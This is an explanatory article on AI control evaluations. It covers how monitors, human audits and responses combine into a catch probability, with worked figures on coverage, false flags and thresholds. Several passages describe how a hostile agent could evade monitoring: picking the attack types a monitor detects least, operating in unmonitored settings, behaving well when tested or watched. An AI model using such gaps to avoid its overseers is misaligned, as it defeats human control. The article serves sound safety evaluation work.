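# AI control evaluations: estimating detection, audit capacity and response

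## What a control evaluation measures

A control evaluation estimates how well safeguards would hold if an AI system tried to cause harm. Most of these evaluations test safeguards on agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions, such as running code or sending messages. AI companies now give agents a good deal of their internal work, including safety research and the training of new models, and an agent with that much access could do serious damage. The safeguards sit outside the model. Software called a monitor watches what the agent does, people investigate suspicious cases, and the company has a way to stop or undo an action. The evaluation estimates what share of harmful actions these safeguards would stop in time.

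### Why assume the worst about one's own model

Developers plan for sabotage by their own models because they cannot rule out having trained a saboteur unintentionally. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that drew on more than 100 experts, calls a model misaligned if it tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society. The report describes an experiment that shows how misalignment can arise by accident. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. During training, an agent that had learned to get the coin would have behaved identically to one that had learned to go to that spot, so nobody watching could have told them apart.

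An agent can also cause harm without being misaligned. *Stress-testing asynchronous monitoring of AI coding agents*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists two other causes: prompt injection, where hostile text in the material an agent reads overrides its instructions, and ordinary mistakes.

Evaluators can test for misalignment by putting a model in situations where it could misbehave and seeing whether it does, but the model may recognise the test. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, says in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that these systems typically notice when someone is testing them, can choose to behave better in tests, and do so. An evaluator therefore cannot tell from a clean result alone whether the model has no harmful aims or recognised the test.

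A control evaluation goes around this problem. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wrote the difference down as a formula in a 2024 post:

P(misaligned and catastrophe) = P(misaligned) × P(catastrophe | misaligned)

The first factor on the right is the chance that the model has harmful aims, and the second is the chance of a catastrophe if it does. Tests for harmful aims are meant to bound the first factor. A control evaluation in effect sets the first factor to 1 and is meant to bound the second. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an evaluator shows that a misaligned model would cause a catastrophe at most 2% of the time. The risk from misalignment is then at most 2%, however likely the model is to have harmful aims, and it is lower if there are separate reasons to think misalignment unlikely.

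A developer can run control evaluations without believing that today's models are plotting. *GDM AI Control Roadmap* (Phuong, Jenner and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind's plan for guarding against its own agents, describes current models as "neither strategic nor egregiously misaligned". It treats control as a second layer of defence in case alignment (the work of giving a model the right aims) fails. It compares agents to employees who need privileged access to do their jobs. A sensible firm limits and logs that access without suspecting anyone in particular. However, the proportion of hostile agents could be far higher than that of hostile employees. The roadmap estimates that malicious insiders make up less than 0.1% of human staff, but if the model behind a company's agents were misaligned, nearly all the agents could be hostile.

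### One coding agent, from request to response

AISI's *How our new Control Red Team is stress-testing frontier monitors* gives an example in which an employee asks a coding agent to fix a bug. The agent instead downloads and runs malware.

A monitor is a model or program that reads an agent's activity and gives it a suspicion score. In most systems that developers now describe, the monitor is a language model with written instructions about what to look for. In METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), the score runs from 0 to 1 and applies to the whole transcript, the record of what the agent did on a task. Running malware should score high and editing a file the agent was asked to fix should score low, but plenty of honest work falls somewhere in between, perhaps including installing an unfamiliar software package. Someone therefore has to choose the threshold above which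 the monitor flags activity. METR set its threshold so that the monitor flagged 5% of innocent runs, in which the agent did only the task it had been given.

How much harm a monitor can prevent depends partly on when it reviews the agent's work. AISI has tested one monitor at Anthropic that reviews each action before it executes, and another at Google DeepMind that reviews agents' reasoning after they have acted. A flag from the first kind can prevent the download. The second kind raises a flag only after the malware has run, and what matters then is how much of the damage the company can still prevent.

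Because a monitor could itself be misaligned, developers usually choose a trusted model for the role. This is a model, usually less capable, that its developer is confident will not deliberately cause harm. Phuong and colleagues treat every model below a certain capability level as trusted because it would be incapable of dangerous adversarial reasoning. But they expect trusted models to fall behind the agents they have to monitor, and AISI notes that developers often use one copy of a possibly misaligned model to oversee another. AISI adds that it does not yet have a way to establish trust in a monitor. For now, whether a model counts as trusted depends on its developer's judgement, and any error in that judgement carries over to an evaluation that relies on it.

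In an audit, a person reviews a flagged action to decide whether it was harmful. People are the scarce part of the system. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), drawing on Anthropic's voluntary reporting, gives a figure of about 100,000 flagged transcripts a week, of which people review about 50, or one in 2,000. AI agents often sort the flagged transcripts first, so the 50 are presumably not a random sample, but the malware transcript could still be flagged and never reach a human reader.

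The last part is the response. Anthropic's 2024 post sketches a hypothetical version of the whole procedure, which the company did not offer as policy. In it, the monitor labels every output "Safe", "Unsure" or "Likely Malign". An "Unsure" output leads to a refusal but no alarm, because too many alarms would be false. A "Likely Malign" output goes to a safety team, and if the team decides that it was malign, the company halts the deployment and publishes a report.

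### Red teams and where the method came from

Testing whether these arrangements work requires a red team, a group of people or models that plays the harmful agent. In the coding example, the red team produces a transcript in which the agent carries out the harmful objective instead of fixing the bug, inside a test environment where the malware can't harm anyone. The evaluators then run the real monitor on that transcript to see whether it raises a flag.

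Evaluators simulate attacks because there are very few real ones to test on. As of July 2026, Phuong and colleagues knew of no natural example of an AI coherently pursuing the goals they worry about, such as sabotaging safety research. Records of misbehaviour by older models are only partly useful because, as Griffin, Makins and colleagues point out in *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (2026), a new model may misbehave in new ways. A company also needs to know how good its defences are before an attack succeeds.

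If a red team is weaker than the agent it simulates, a monitor that stops the red team might still fail against the agent, a concern AISI raises about its own staff. A red team may also have advantages that no deployed agent would have, which would make the safeguards look worse than they are.

The approach dates from the end of 2023, when Greenblatt and colleagues set it out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites their work for the problem of monitoring a system reliably while it tries to evade oversight. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes their method as a contest between a "blue team", which designs the safeguards, and a red team, which tries to subvert them. Other groups took it up from 2024. Anthropic's post that year used control as one of three ways a developer might build a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system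 is safe enough for a stated use. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) listed "AI control" as a research priority. AISI, whose red team had spent over two years testing protections against human misuse, has since set up a second team for harmful actions that agents take of their own accord. Bengio and colleagues still called the field nascent in February 2026. Later that year Griffin and colleagues pointed to control-style evaluations in recent system cards (the documents that developers publish about a new model) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

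### How Anthropic and OpenAI test their monitoring

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a 2026 study by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, is the fullest outside look at current practice. Offline monitoring means reviewing an agent's actions after it has taken them. Anthropic and OpenAI both test their offline monitors by seeing which synthetic attacks they flag. Synthetic attacks are transcripts constructed to contain the kind of harmful action a misaligned AI might take.

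GovAI criticizes the companies for what they leave out of their published results. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag the synthetic attacks, but not how many of the attacks reach a human reviewer. Later filters can discard a flagged transcript, so this is a large omission given the one-in-2,000 ratio above.

OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI observes that outsiders learn little from this if employees only notice the obvious cases. According to IT Brief UK, a technology news site, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 conversations set off alerts of moderate severity, and no real conversation reached the highest level, which is for things like coherent scheming. The absence of top-level alerts could mean that the agents never schemed or that the monitor cannot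 recognise scheming. Synthetic attacks are useful because the tester knows the right answer in advance and can count the misses. GovAI concludes that outsiders cannot judge from public information how effective either company's monitoring is overall, and it asks both to report more.

### Why a single score is not enough

A control evaluation's score depends on the test attacks as well as the monitor. If a developer reports that its safeguards stopped 98% of attacks in testing, the monitor may be excellent or the attacks may have been weak, and readers can't tell which from that figure alone. Griffin and colleagues found that one monitor's miss rate ranged from under 1% to 23% when only the test attacks changed. To judge a monitor by its score, readers therefore also need a description of the attacks and a reason to think that real ones would be no harder to catch.

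An overall score also doesn't show which part of the system most needs improvement. Suppose two companies each plant 100 attacks. At the first, the monitor flags 90 and people have time to review half of those. At the second, the monitor flags only 50, but people review 90% of them. Both companies score 45% because 45 attacks reach a human reviewer. The first needs more reviewers or a better way of choosing what they read, while the second needs a better monitor.

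METR's framework, as Griffin and colleagues summarise it, divides the problem into four questions: which agents the company monitors, whether agents can break the monitor, whether they can hide an attack from it, and whether they can get an attack past people even after the monitor flags it. The first is easy to overlook, because a test of the monitor doesn't cover activity the monitor never reads. At the end of August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* announced that the company had extended offline monitoring to most other forms of internal use of its frontier agents, which implies that a fair amount of that use had not been monitored offline before.

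A finer breakdown follows a harmful action from the monitor to the reviewer to the response, and multiplies the probabilities that each stage succeeds to get the probability of catching the action. It is harder to combine findings about the stages into an overall estimate than to divide the evaluation into stages. AISI can find weaknesses in a monitor, but it lists as an open question how to use those findings to estimate how likely a given agent is to evade a safeguard.

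### Safety against usefulness

A company could prevent every harmful action by blocking everything its agents try to do, but then the agents couldn't do useful work such as fixing bugs. Letting everything through would preserve their usefulness but provide no protection. Real safeguards fall between these extremes, and where they fall depends largely on the threshold for intervening.

According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Anthropic's 100,000 weekly flags amount to one or two in every thousand transcripts, which implies a total of roughly 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. METR's threshold, chosen for a research test, flagged 5% of innocent runs. At that rate, Anthropic would face roughly 2.5 to 5 million flags a week and still have only enough reviewers to check about 50.

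Control measures have drawbacks besides false alarms. Phuong and colleagues describe difficult trade-offs between security and the speed at which developers can work, and they expect controls to become more expensive as models become more capable. Anthropic noted in 2024 that a control argument may require a developer to restrict where it uses a model, which can reduce revenue or prevent very beneficial uses. The developer might even have to delay a model because its monitoring was too inaccurate, with essentially no concrete evidence that the model was a threat. Such a delay would be hard for a company with competitors to accept, but it can be necessary because the control argument assumes the worst about the model.

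Evaluators need to report how much harmless work a monitor flags alongside how many attacks it catches. A monitor that catches 90% of test attacks and flags 5% of harmless work may well protect a company less than one that catches 80% and flags 0.1%, if the first produces far more flags than anyone can read.

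## Defining the harm and writing down the chain of safeguards

Before estimating what share of harmful actions a company's safeguards stop, an evaluator has to decide what counts as harm, what unit to count and what period to cover. Different choices can produce very different estimates for the same safeguards.

### Naming the harm, the unit and the period

If a coding agent downloads and runs malware instead of fixing a bug, an evaluator could define the harm as the malware starting to run, or as the malware copying customer records to an outside server. If the company needs ten minutes to respond, its response comes too late under the first definition but may be in time under the second. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), which proposes an AI evaluation method that nobody has yet tested in practice, treats a failure and a harm as separate events because a company can contain a failure before it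 hurts anyone.

*Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) says that chemical safety studies often define the consequence loosely, which leads to both over- and underestimates of the risk. For example, engineers test pressure vessels at 130% or 150% of the pressure at which the relief valve should open, and Bridges and his colleagues would not expect a rupture until 300% or 400% of the vessel's rated maximum. Yet some teams assume that a vessel will fail catastrophically as soon as the pressure passes the point at which the valve should open. An evaluator who treats every unapproved software download as a catastrophe makes much the same mistake.

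Harm can be counted by action, by task or by whole deployment. Suppose a task of 50 actions contains ten harmful ones, and the monitor flags only one of them. Counting by task gives one catch, because flagging any harmful action is enough, while counting by action gives one catch and nine misses. Either count is defensible, but multiplying a detection rate per task by a recognition rate per action gives a meaningless result. This mistake is easy to make because some monitors score whole transcripts and others score single actions. A whole deployment is the better unit for a harm that can happen only once, such as the theft of a model's weights.

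The time period matters when the evaluator turns a probability into a number of harms. Safeguards that miss four harmful actions a week miss about 200 a year, and a company might accept four but not 200.

The evaluator also needs to know whether a single act can cause the harm. Srivastava sorts an agent's actions into four classes: those with no external effect, those the system can reverse automatically, those that take effort or compensation to reverse, and those nobody can reverse. Deleting the only copy of a dataset is in the last class. One missed act is enough to cause the harm, so the safeguards have to work every time. Other harms build up over many acts. An agent trying to skew a safety research project might have to alter dozens of results, each easy to correct. In that case, the company may need to catch the agent only once, provided it then checks the rest of the agent's work.

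### Multiplying the stages

To stop a single harmful action, the safeguards described so far have to succeed five times in a row. Each stage has its own rate:

- Coverage (c) is the share of harmful actions that the monitor sees at all.
- The detection rate (d) is the share of monitored harmful actions that the monitor flags.
- The review share (q) is the share of flagged harmful actions that a person reviews.
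- The recognition rate (h) is the share of reviewed harmful actions that the reviewer judges to be harmful.
- The timely-response rate (r) is the share of recognised harmful actions that the company stops before the harm is done.

The catch probability is the chance that a harmful action passes through all five stages and the company stops it:

catch probability = c × d × q × h × r

This follows from the chain rule of probability, which says that the chance of A and B both happening is the chance of A times the chance of B given A. It is easiest to see with counts. Imagine 10,000 harmful actions. The monitor sees 9,500 of them and flags 7,600. People review all 7,600 and recognise 6,840 as harmful, and the company stops 5,814 in time. Each rate is one of these counts divided by the count before it:

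(9,500 / 10,000) × (7,600 / 9,500) × (7,600 / 7,600) × (6,840 / 7,600) × (5,814 / 6,840)

All the counts cancel except the last and the first, which leaves 5,814 / 10,000, or 58.1%. The stages don't have to be independent, so the product would be right even if the monitor and the reviewers found exactly the same attacks difficult. Srivastava makes the same point about a shorter chain of detecting a failure, intervening in time and containing it.

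The evaluator has to measure each stage's rate on the actions that reach that stage. Suppose half of a red team's attacks are blatant and half are subtle. The monitor flags all the blatant ones and 60% of the subtle ones, so it flags 80% overall. Reviewers recognise all the blatant attacks and half of the subtle ones. If the evaluator tests the reviewers on the whole set of attacks, they score 75%, and the two stages together appear to catch 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%. But reviewers mostly see flagged attacks, a larger proportion of which are blatant. They score 81% on flagged attacks, so the two stages actually catch 0.80 × 0.81 = 65%.

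In that example the shortcut made the safeguards look worse than they are, but it can easily make them look better. If a company runs its response drills on obvious attacks that reviewers recognise within minutes, it will overestimate r for attacks that take reviewers a day to work out.

Concluding that safeguards with a catch probability of 58% prevent 58% of the harm requires several extra assumptions, which Srivastava lists. One is that the failures the safeguards miss are no more likely to cause harm than the ones they catch. If a monitor mostly catches minor cases, the safeguards prevent less of the harm than the percentage suggests.

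### A worked example

The numbers above come from an invented company used in the rest of the calculations. Its agents take 100,000 actions a week, of which 10 are harmful. Its audit budget (the number of actions people can review in a given period) is 500 a week. Its rates are c = 0.95, d = 0.80, q = 1, h = 0.90 and r = 0.85. The figure of ten harmful actions a week is an assumption for the test, not a guess about how today's agents behave.

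The company's monitor also has a false-flag rate (f) of 0.005, which is the share of monitored harmless actions that it flags. This rate doesn't appear in the formula, but it determines whether q can be 1. If the monitor also covers 95% of the harmless actions, it raises about 475 false flags a week on top of 7 or 8 correct ones. The total of about 483 just fits the audit budget, so people can review every flag.

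| What happens to a harmful action | Rate at this stage | Share of all harmful actions | Gain in catch probability if this stage were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor never sees it | c = 0.95 | 5.0% | 3.1 points |
| The monitor sees it but does not flag it | d = 0.80 | 19.0% | 14.5 points |
| The monitor flags it but nobody reviews it | q = 1 | 0% | 0 points |
| The reviewer judges it harmless | h = 0.90 | 7.6% | 6.5 points |
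| The response comes too late | r = 0.85 | 10.3% | 10.3 points |
| The company stops it in time | | 58.1% | |

In an average week the company stops about six of the ten harmful actions. Nearly half of the failures occur because the monitor checks an action but doesn't flag it, and perfecting the monitor would help more than perfecting any other stage. It would raise the share of actions stopped by 14.5 percentage points, less than the 19.0 lost at that stage, because reviewers would misjudge some of the newly flagged actions and the company would respond too late to others. Response is the last stage, so perfecting it would recover everything lost there.

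No company is going to perfect a stage, though, and the choice between modest improvements is much less clear. Raising d by five percentage points gains 3.6 points, while the same increase gains 3.4 for r, 3.2 for h and 3.1 for c. These differences are small, so the company should probably start with whichever improvement is easiest, taking into account any extra audits it would require. Lowering the monitor's threshold, for example, would produce more false flags, and this company has only about 17 audits a week to spare.

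The invented company's 58.1% catch probability depends heavily on the assumption that q = 1. It would fall to 0.03% if people reviewed only one in 2,000 flagged harmful actions, the ratio reported for Anthropic's flagged transcripts. Sorting the flags effectively before people read them would raise the probability above 0.03%.

### One act against many

Now suppose an agent makes five harmful attempts, each facing the same safeguards, with independent outcomes. If one uncaught attempt is enough to cause the harm, the company has to catch all five. The probability of that is 0.581⁵, or about 7%, so at least one attempt gets through 93% of the time. If the harm requires all five attempts to go uncaught, the agent succeeds with probability 0.419⁵, or 1.3%.

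The same 58.1% detection rate therefore gives very poor protection against one kind of harm and fairly good protection against another. To cut the chance of the first kind from 93% to 1%, the company would need to catch 99.8% of individual acts. A harm that requires any three of the five acts to go uncaught falls in between, and would occur about 35% of the time.

These numbers depend on what the company does after a catch. The 93% applies if the agent keeps making attempts after being caught. If the company shuts the agent down after the first catch, before the next attempt, an act can get through only if the first one does, and the probability drops to 41.9%.

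Timing also matters for the harm that needs all five acts. Matter (2007), in *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems*, a training chapter on guarding nuclear sites, counts detection only up to a "critical detection point", the last point on an intruder's route at which the guards, once alerted, could still arrive before the intruder has finished. Suppose our company responds too slowly to prevent the harm if it first detects the agent at the fourth or fifth act. Then only detection at one of the first three acts can prevent the harm, and the agent succeeds 7.3% of the time instead of 1.3%.

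These figures depend on the acts being independent, and several acts by one agent against one monitor probably aren't. A shared blind spot would move both the 93% and the 1.3% towards 41.9%, the chance of missing a single act.

### What chemical plants do

Process engineers have done similar arithmetic for decades. Several chemical companies developed layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA) internally in the 1990s, and the first textbook on it came out in 2001. Bridges and colleagues, two of whom were its principal authors, think that engineers have probably carried out several million of these analyses since. The method, as *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025) sets it out, starts with how often something goes wrong and multiplies by the probability that each protective layer fails:

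frequency of accident = frequency of initiating event × p₁ × p₂ × ...

Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, describes a tank whose outlet valve closes unexpectedly about once a year, causing pressure to build up inside. An automatic shutdown system fails to respond one time in 100, and a mechanical relief valve fails one time in 10, so the tank reaches a dangerous pressure about once in 1,000 years.

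Each of those failure rates is a probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that a safety system doesn't work when it is needed. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels by PFD for functions that face less than one demand a year. The lowest level requires a PFD below 0.1, and the highest requires one below 0.0001. The invented company's safeguards have a PFD of 0.419, more than four times the limit for the lowest level. They also face about 520 demands a year, and for systems used that often, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour. The lowest level allows less than one in 100,000 hours, while this company would let a harmful action through about every 40 hours.

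LOPA multiplies the layers' chances of failure because each layer could prevent the accident alone, whereas the catch probability multiplies the stages' chances of success because all five have to work. The whole chain from monitor to response is therefore a single layer in LOPA's terms. Adding a second layer, such as a restricted environment that blocks half of whatever the first layer misses, would cut the company's misses from 41.9% to 20.9%. Adding another stage to the chain would lower the catch probability. If a manager had to approve every response and wrongly refused 5% of the time, it would fall from 58.1% to 55.2%.

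Bridges and colleagues say that the rule newcomers find hardest is that a layer's PFD has to include everything the layer depends on. Studies at several companies found that the relief valves themselves had a PFD between 0.001 and 0.02. But the probability that someone had left a shut-off valve beside the relief valve closed was between 0.01 and 0.04, so this was often the bigger problem. Similarly, a developer that reports only its monitor's miss rate leaves out failures in the rest of the chain. In the worked example, the monitor misses 20% of what it sees, while the safeguards as a whole miss 41.9%. Bridges and colleagues also say that most companies they deal with inspect their equipment but have no programme for testing how people respond to critical alarms. An AI company could similarly end up measuring c and d carefully and guessing h and r.

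LOPA also requires its layers to be independent of each other and of the initiating event. If they aren't, engineers must use more elaborate methods such as fault trees, which model shared causes explicitly. HSE (2016), Britain's workplace safety regulator, considers LOPA poorly suited to complex systems and warns that it is difficult to show that human operators' tasks are independent. The catch probability doesn't require independence within one chain, because an evaluator measures each stage on the cases that the previous stage passed on. But the company would have to show independence if it wanted credit for a second layer. Bridges and colleagues don't allow an analyst to count the same work group twice in one scenario, so under their rule a company couldn't present one team of reviewers as two separate defences.

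### Where the comparison fails

A valve may stick because of corrosion or poor maintenance, but it can't time its failure for a day when the pressure is high and the shutdown system is out of service. Engineers can therefore test a valve repeatedly and use its average failure rate as a forecast.

The forecast is already unreliable for ordinary software. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) points out that software failures are systematic rather than random, so engineers can't measure them the way they measure failures from hardware wear. They rely instead on stricter development methods for more critical systems, and many of those methods, including formal verification, don't carry over to machine-learning models. A monitor's misses may also be systematic, so a monitor that misses one attack may well miss every attack like it.

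A hostile agent adds to the difficulty because it may be able to choose its attack. Suppose the monitor detects 95% of one kind of harmful action and 65% of another. A test with equal numbers of each would give the 80% detection rate used in the worked example. If the agent always chose the second kind, the detection rate would be 65%, and the catch probability would fall from 58.1% to 47.2%.

The people who guard nuclear sites plan for an opponent who chooses how to attack, so their methods fit AI control more closely than LOPA does. Matter defines a site's effectiveness as the probability that guards interrupt an intruder multiplied by the probability that they stop an intruder they have interrupted. Both probabilities have to refer to the same scenario, just as each rate in the control chain has to refer to the cases that reached that stage. The analyst calculates this product for every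 route into the site and rates the whole site by the lowest.

Rating safeguards by their weakest point may be too harsh on an AI company, since an agent might not know where that point is. If the agent does know, the average over test attacks is too generous. For the two kinds of action above, the true figure presumably lies between 47.2% and 58.1%, depending on how much the agent has learned about the monitor.

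Control evaluators also lack a reliable count of how often trouble starts, which plant engineers have. A plant's records may show how often a valve closes unexpectedly, and installing a better alarm won't change that rate. Srivastava notes that the probability of someone attempting to misuse an AI system changes with the controls in place. The same could be true of a hostile agent, which might hold back under a strong monitor and act once the company relaxed it. A few months without an attempt therefore wouldn't justify lowering the ten attempts a week in the worked example to zero.

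## Measuring what the monitor detects

Coverage and the detection rate require different evidence. Testers can measure the detection rate by giving the monitor a set of attacks and counting how many it flags. To measure coverage, they have to find out what agents did while unmonitored.

### Counting what the monitor never reads

A monitor's log lists only the activity the monitor has read, so an evaluator needs a second, independent record. Billing records for computing time might work, as might logs from the servers that run the model. Dividing the activity in the monitor's log by the activity in the second record gives the share of all activity that the monitor covers.

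That share is only a proxy for c, the share of harmful actions that the monitor reads. Suppose the invented company's monitor reads 95% of all actions, but half of the harmful ones are in the other 5%, perhaps because an unusual set-up that nobody connected to the monitor also has unusual privileges. Then c is 0.50, and the catch probability is 31% rather than 58%. A hostile agent that knew which activity went unread could lower c further.

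A high detection rate is not evidence of high coverage. If testers feed attacks straight into the monitor, two companies with the same monitor will get the same detection rate, even if one has connected it to 99% of its agents' work and the other to 50%. Testers can account for coverage by planting synthetic attacks where agents actually work and measuring the share that gets flagged. That share equals coverage times detection rate (c × d), provided testers also plant attacks in places where nobody has checked that a monitor is running.

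A gap in coverage can go unnoticed for a long time. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a blogger's reading of the report of that name, describes a case involving people rather than agents. Between May 2025 and April 2026, outside contractors who provide feedback on Claude's answers had about 133 million exchanges with it while the classifiers that block dangerous biology requests were off. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the log of their flags.

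The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic later used another model, Claude Sonnet 5, to check everything the contractors had written. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming, and staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. How reassuring this is depends on Sonnet 5's detection rate. Staff also read 30 randomly chosen transcripts, but those came from the red-teaming, so they don't show how much Sonnet 5 missed in the contractors' ordinary conversations.

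### What Anthropic and OpenAI say they cover

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes how the company monitors its internal use of Claude. According to a summary by ai.rud.is, Anthropic's offline monitors covered between 0.02% and 100% of traffic, depending on the setting. About half of the text from its agents reached the monitor that processes both the instructions and the model's output. Anthropic acknowledged that some agent activity was not monitored, and it expanded its coverage later in August.

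At a sampling rate of 0.02%, the monitor reads one item in 5,000. If the invented company sampled at that rate and its other stages stayed the same, it would stop about one harmful action in 8,000. Sampling works better against harm that builds up. If a monitor reads a random 1% of actions and an agent repeats a harmful act 300 times, the monitor has a 95% chance of reading at least one. If the act does irreversible damage the first time, the monitor has a 1% chance of reading it.

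OpenAI's monitoring coverage figures depend heavily on which traffic the company counts. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported an earlier claim that less than 0.1% of traffic from the company's internal coding agents remained outside monitoring. That total didn't include OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations. The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 began in those evaluations, where OpenAI had no misalignment monitors running, according to Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology news site. Even for the coding traffic, the claim may have been too optimistic. An outside review by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that around 10% of the coding traffic OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unread between May and July.

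In August, OpenAI admitted in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that monitoring had not covered every run in which models used tools. The company now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. By October, monitoring also covered most of the work done by somewhat weaker models, Diario TI reports. In November, OpenAI claimed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that monitoring covered "most internal and external deployment settings", including every internal deployment that uses tools. Coverage has expanded greatly, but "most" could mean 55% or 99%, which would give very different values of c in the formula.

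### Why most flags are false

The invented company's monitor raises about 475 false flags in an average week and only 7.6 correct ones, so under 2% of its flags are real. The general formula is

share of flags that are real = (d × b) / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

where b, the base rate, is the share of monitored actions that are harmful. Here b is 0.0001, and the result is 1.6%.

Better detection would barely raise the share of flags that are correct. Even if the monitor flagged all 9.5 of the harmful actions it reads in an average week, under 2% of its flags would be correct. Cutting the false-flag rate to a tenth would raise that share to 14%. The monitor could flag no more than one in 12,500 harmless actions if half its flags were to be correct.

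Intrusion detection is the search for signs of hacking in a computer system's records. Around 2000, the computer security researcher Stefan Axelsson pointed out that intrusions are so rare among ordinary events that a detector's usefulness depends mainly on how few false alarms it raises.

A monitor can still be very useful when 98% of its flags are false. To find one harmful action, the company's reviewers would have to read 10,000 actions picked at random, but only about 63 flagged actions. False flags take time to read, though, and according to Diario TI they are also the reason OpenAI can't keep its alerts running around the clock for all its workloads.

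Evaluators can easily overlook the problem because test sets often contain a large share of harmful cases. In 2025 Anthropic reported a preliminary test of a classifier for questions about nuclear weapons. On synthetic data, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful questions, flagged no harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all questions correctly. If every label was either harmful or harmless, nearly three-quarters of the test questions must have been harmful. Anthropic notes that nuclear conversations are rare in real use.

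A classifier that raises no false flags in a test may still raise some in use. By a standard rule of thumb, if it raises none on n harmless cases, its true false-flag rate could plausibly be as high as 3/n. A clean result on 100 harmless cases therefore can't rule out a rate of 3%, which would give the invented company about 2,850 false flags a week.

Companies can get a much better estimate of f from their ordinary traffic. In the example, nearly all of this traffic is harmless, so the share that the monitor flags is close to f. The invented company's monitor flags 0.508% of traffic, and the true f is 0.500%. The detection rate, d, is harder to estimate because someone has to construct the harmful cases. If the monitor flags 80 out of 100 test attacks, the 95% confidence interval for d runs from about 71% to 87%, even if the attacks perfectly resemble real ones.

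### Choosing a threshold

To set a threshold for a false-flag rate of 0.5%, an evaluator can have the monitor score 10,000 harmless actions and put the threshold just below the 50th-highest score. The detection rate at that threshold is the share of test attacks that score above it. Plotting the detection rate, d, against the false-flag rate, f, for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It starts at the bottom left, where the threshold is so high that the monitor flags nothing, and ends at the top right, where the monitor flags everything. A monitor that scored actions at random would produce a straight diagonal line.

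Moving the threshold picks a different point on the curve without making the monitor better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones. For example, Anthropic gave the classifiers that block dangerous requests to Claude Fable 5 a wider safety margin than it had used for earlier models. They block more harmless requests as a result, but Anthropic can be more confident that they stop harmful ones.

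The table gives an invented curve for the company's monitor. It assumes that people can review 500 flags a week, that they pick 500 at random when there are more, and that the other rates stay the same.

| False-flag rate (f) | Detection rate (d) | Flags a week | Share of flags that are real | Catch probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 55% | 53 | 9.9% | 40% |
| 0.2% | 70% | 197 | 3.4% | 51% |
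| 0.5% | 80% | 483 | 1.6% | 58% |
| 2% | 90% | 1,908 | 0.4% | 17% |
| 10% | 97% | 9,508 | 0.1% | 4% |

Lowering the threshold lets the company stop more attacks until the flags fill the audit budget. Beyond that point, the monitor detects more attacks but the company stops fewer, because reviewers don't read most of the flags. Reviewers could avoid this drop by reading the highest-scoring flags first, but then they would rarely reach the extra flags from the lower threshold.

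Researchers often summarize an ROC curve by the area under it. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful action gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one (counting ties as half), so it is 1 for a perfect monitor and 0.5 for random scoring. The area can be badly misleading for a company that can tolerate a false-flag rate of only about 0.5%, because about 99.5% of the graph's width covers false-flag rates higher than that.

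A monitor can have a larger area under its ROC curve than another and still catch fewer attacks at the threshold a company would use. Suppose monitor A detects 80% of attacks at a false-flag rate of 0.5%, and its curve then rises in a straight line to the top right corner. Monitor B detects 30% at 0.5% and 95% at 5%. Joining the known points with straight lines gives an area of about 0.90 for A and 0.96 for B. At the threshold for which the company has enough audit capacity, however, the catch probability would be 58% with A and 22% with B.

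An evaluator can instead measure the area under only the part of the curve where the false-flag rate is manageable, or report the detection rate at a stated false-flag rate. METR took the second approach, using a threshold that flagged 5% of innocent runs. The stated rate still has to be manageable for the company. At 5%, the invented company would get about 4,750 false flags a week.

### When one classifier grades another

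Real traffic isn't labelled with correct answers, so developers sometimes measure a monitor against a more powerful one. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test at Anthropic. After each of Claude's responses, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to state whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how high a priority it should have for human review and whether Claude refused. This takes little extra compute because the processed conversation is still in memory and Claude only has to write a few more words.

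At a 1% false-positive rate on Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had marked as possibly harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, self-assessment has run on a large part of Claude's traffic since June, and it flags conversations for later investigation without blocking them.

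The 78% measures agreement with the stronger classifier, so self-assessment could catch a higher or lower share of truly harmful conversations. Suppose the stronger classifier finds 60% of all harmful conversations and never flags a harmless one. Self-assessment then catches 78% of that 60%, or 47% of all harmful conversations. Its true detection rate is 47% if it catches none of the remaining 40% and 87% if it catches all of them, but the test result is 78% in both cases.

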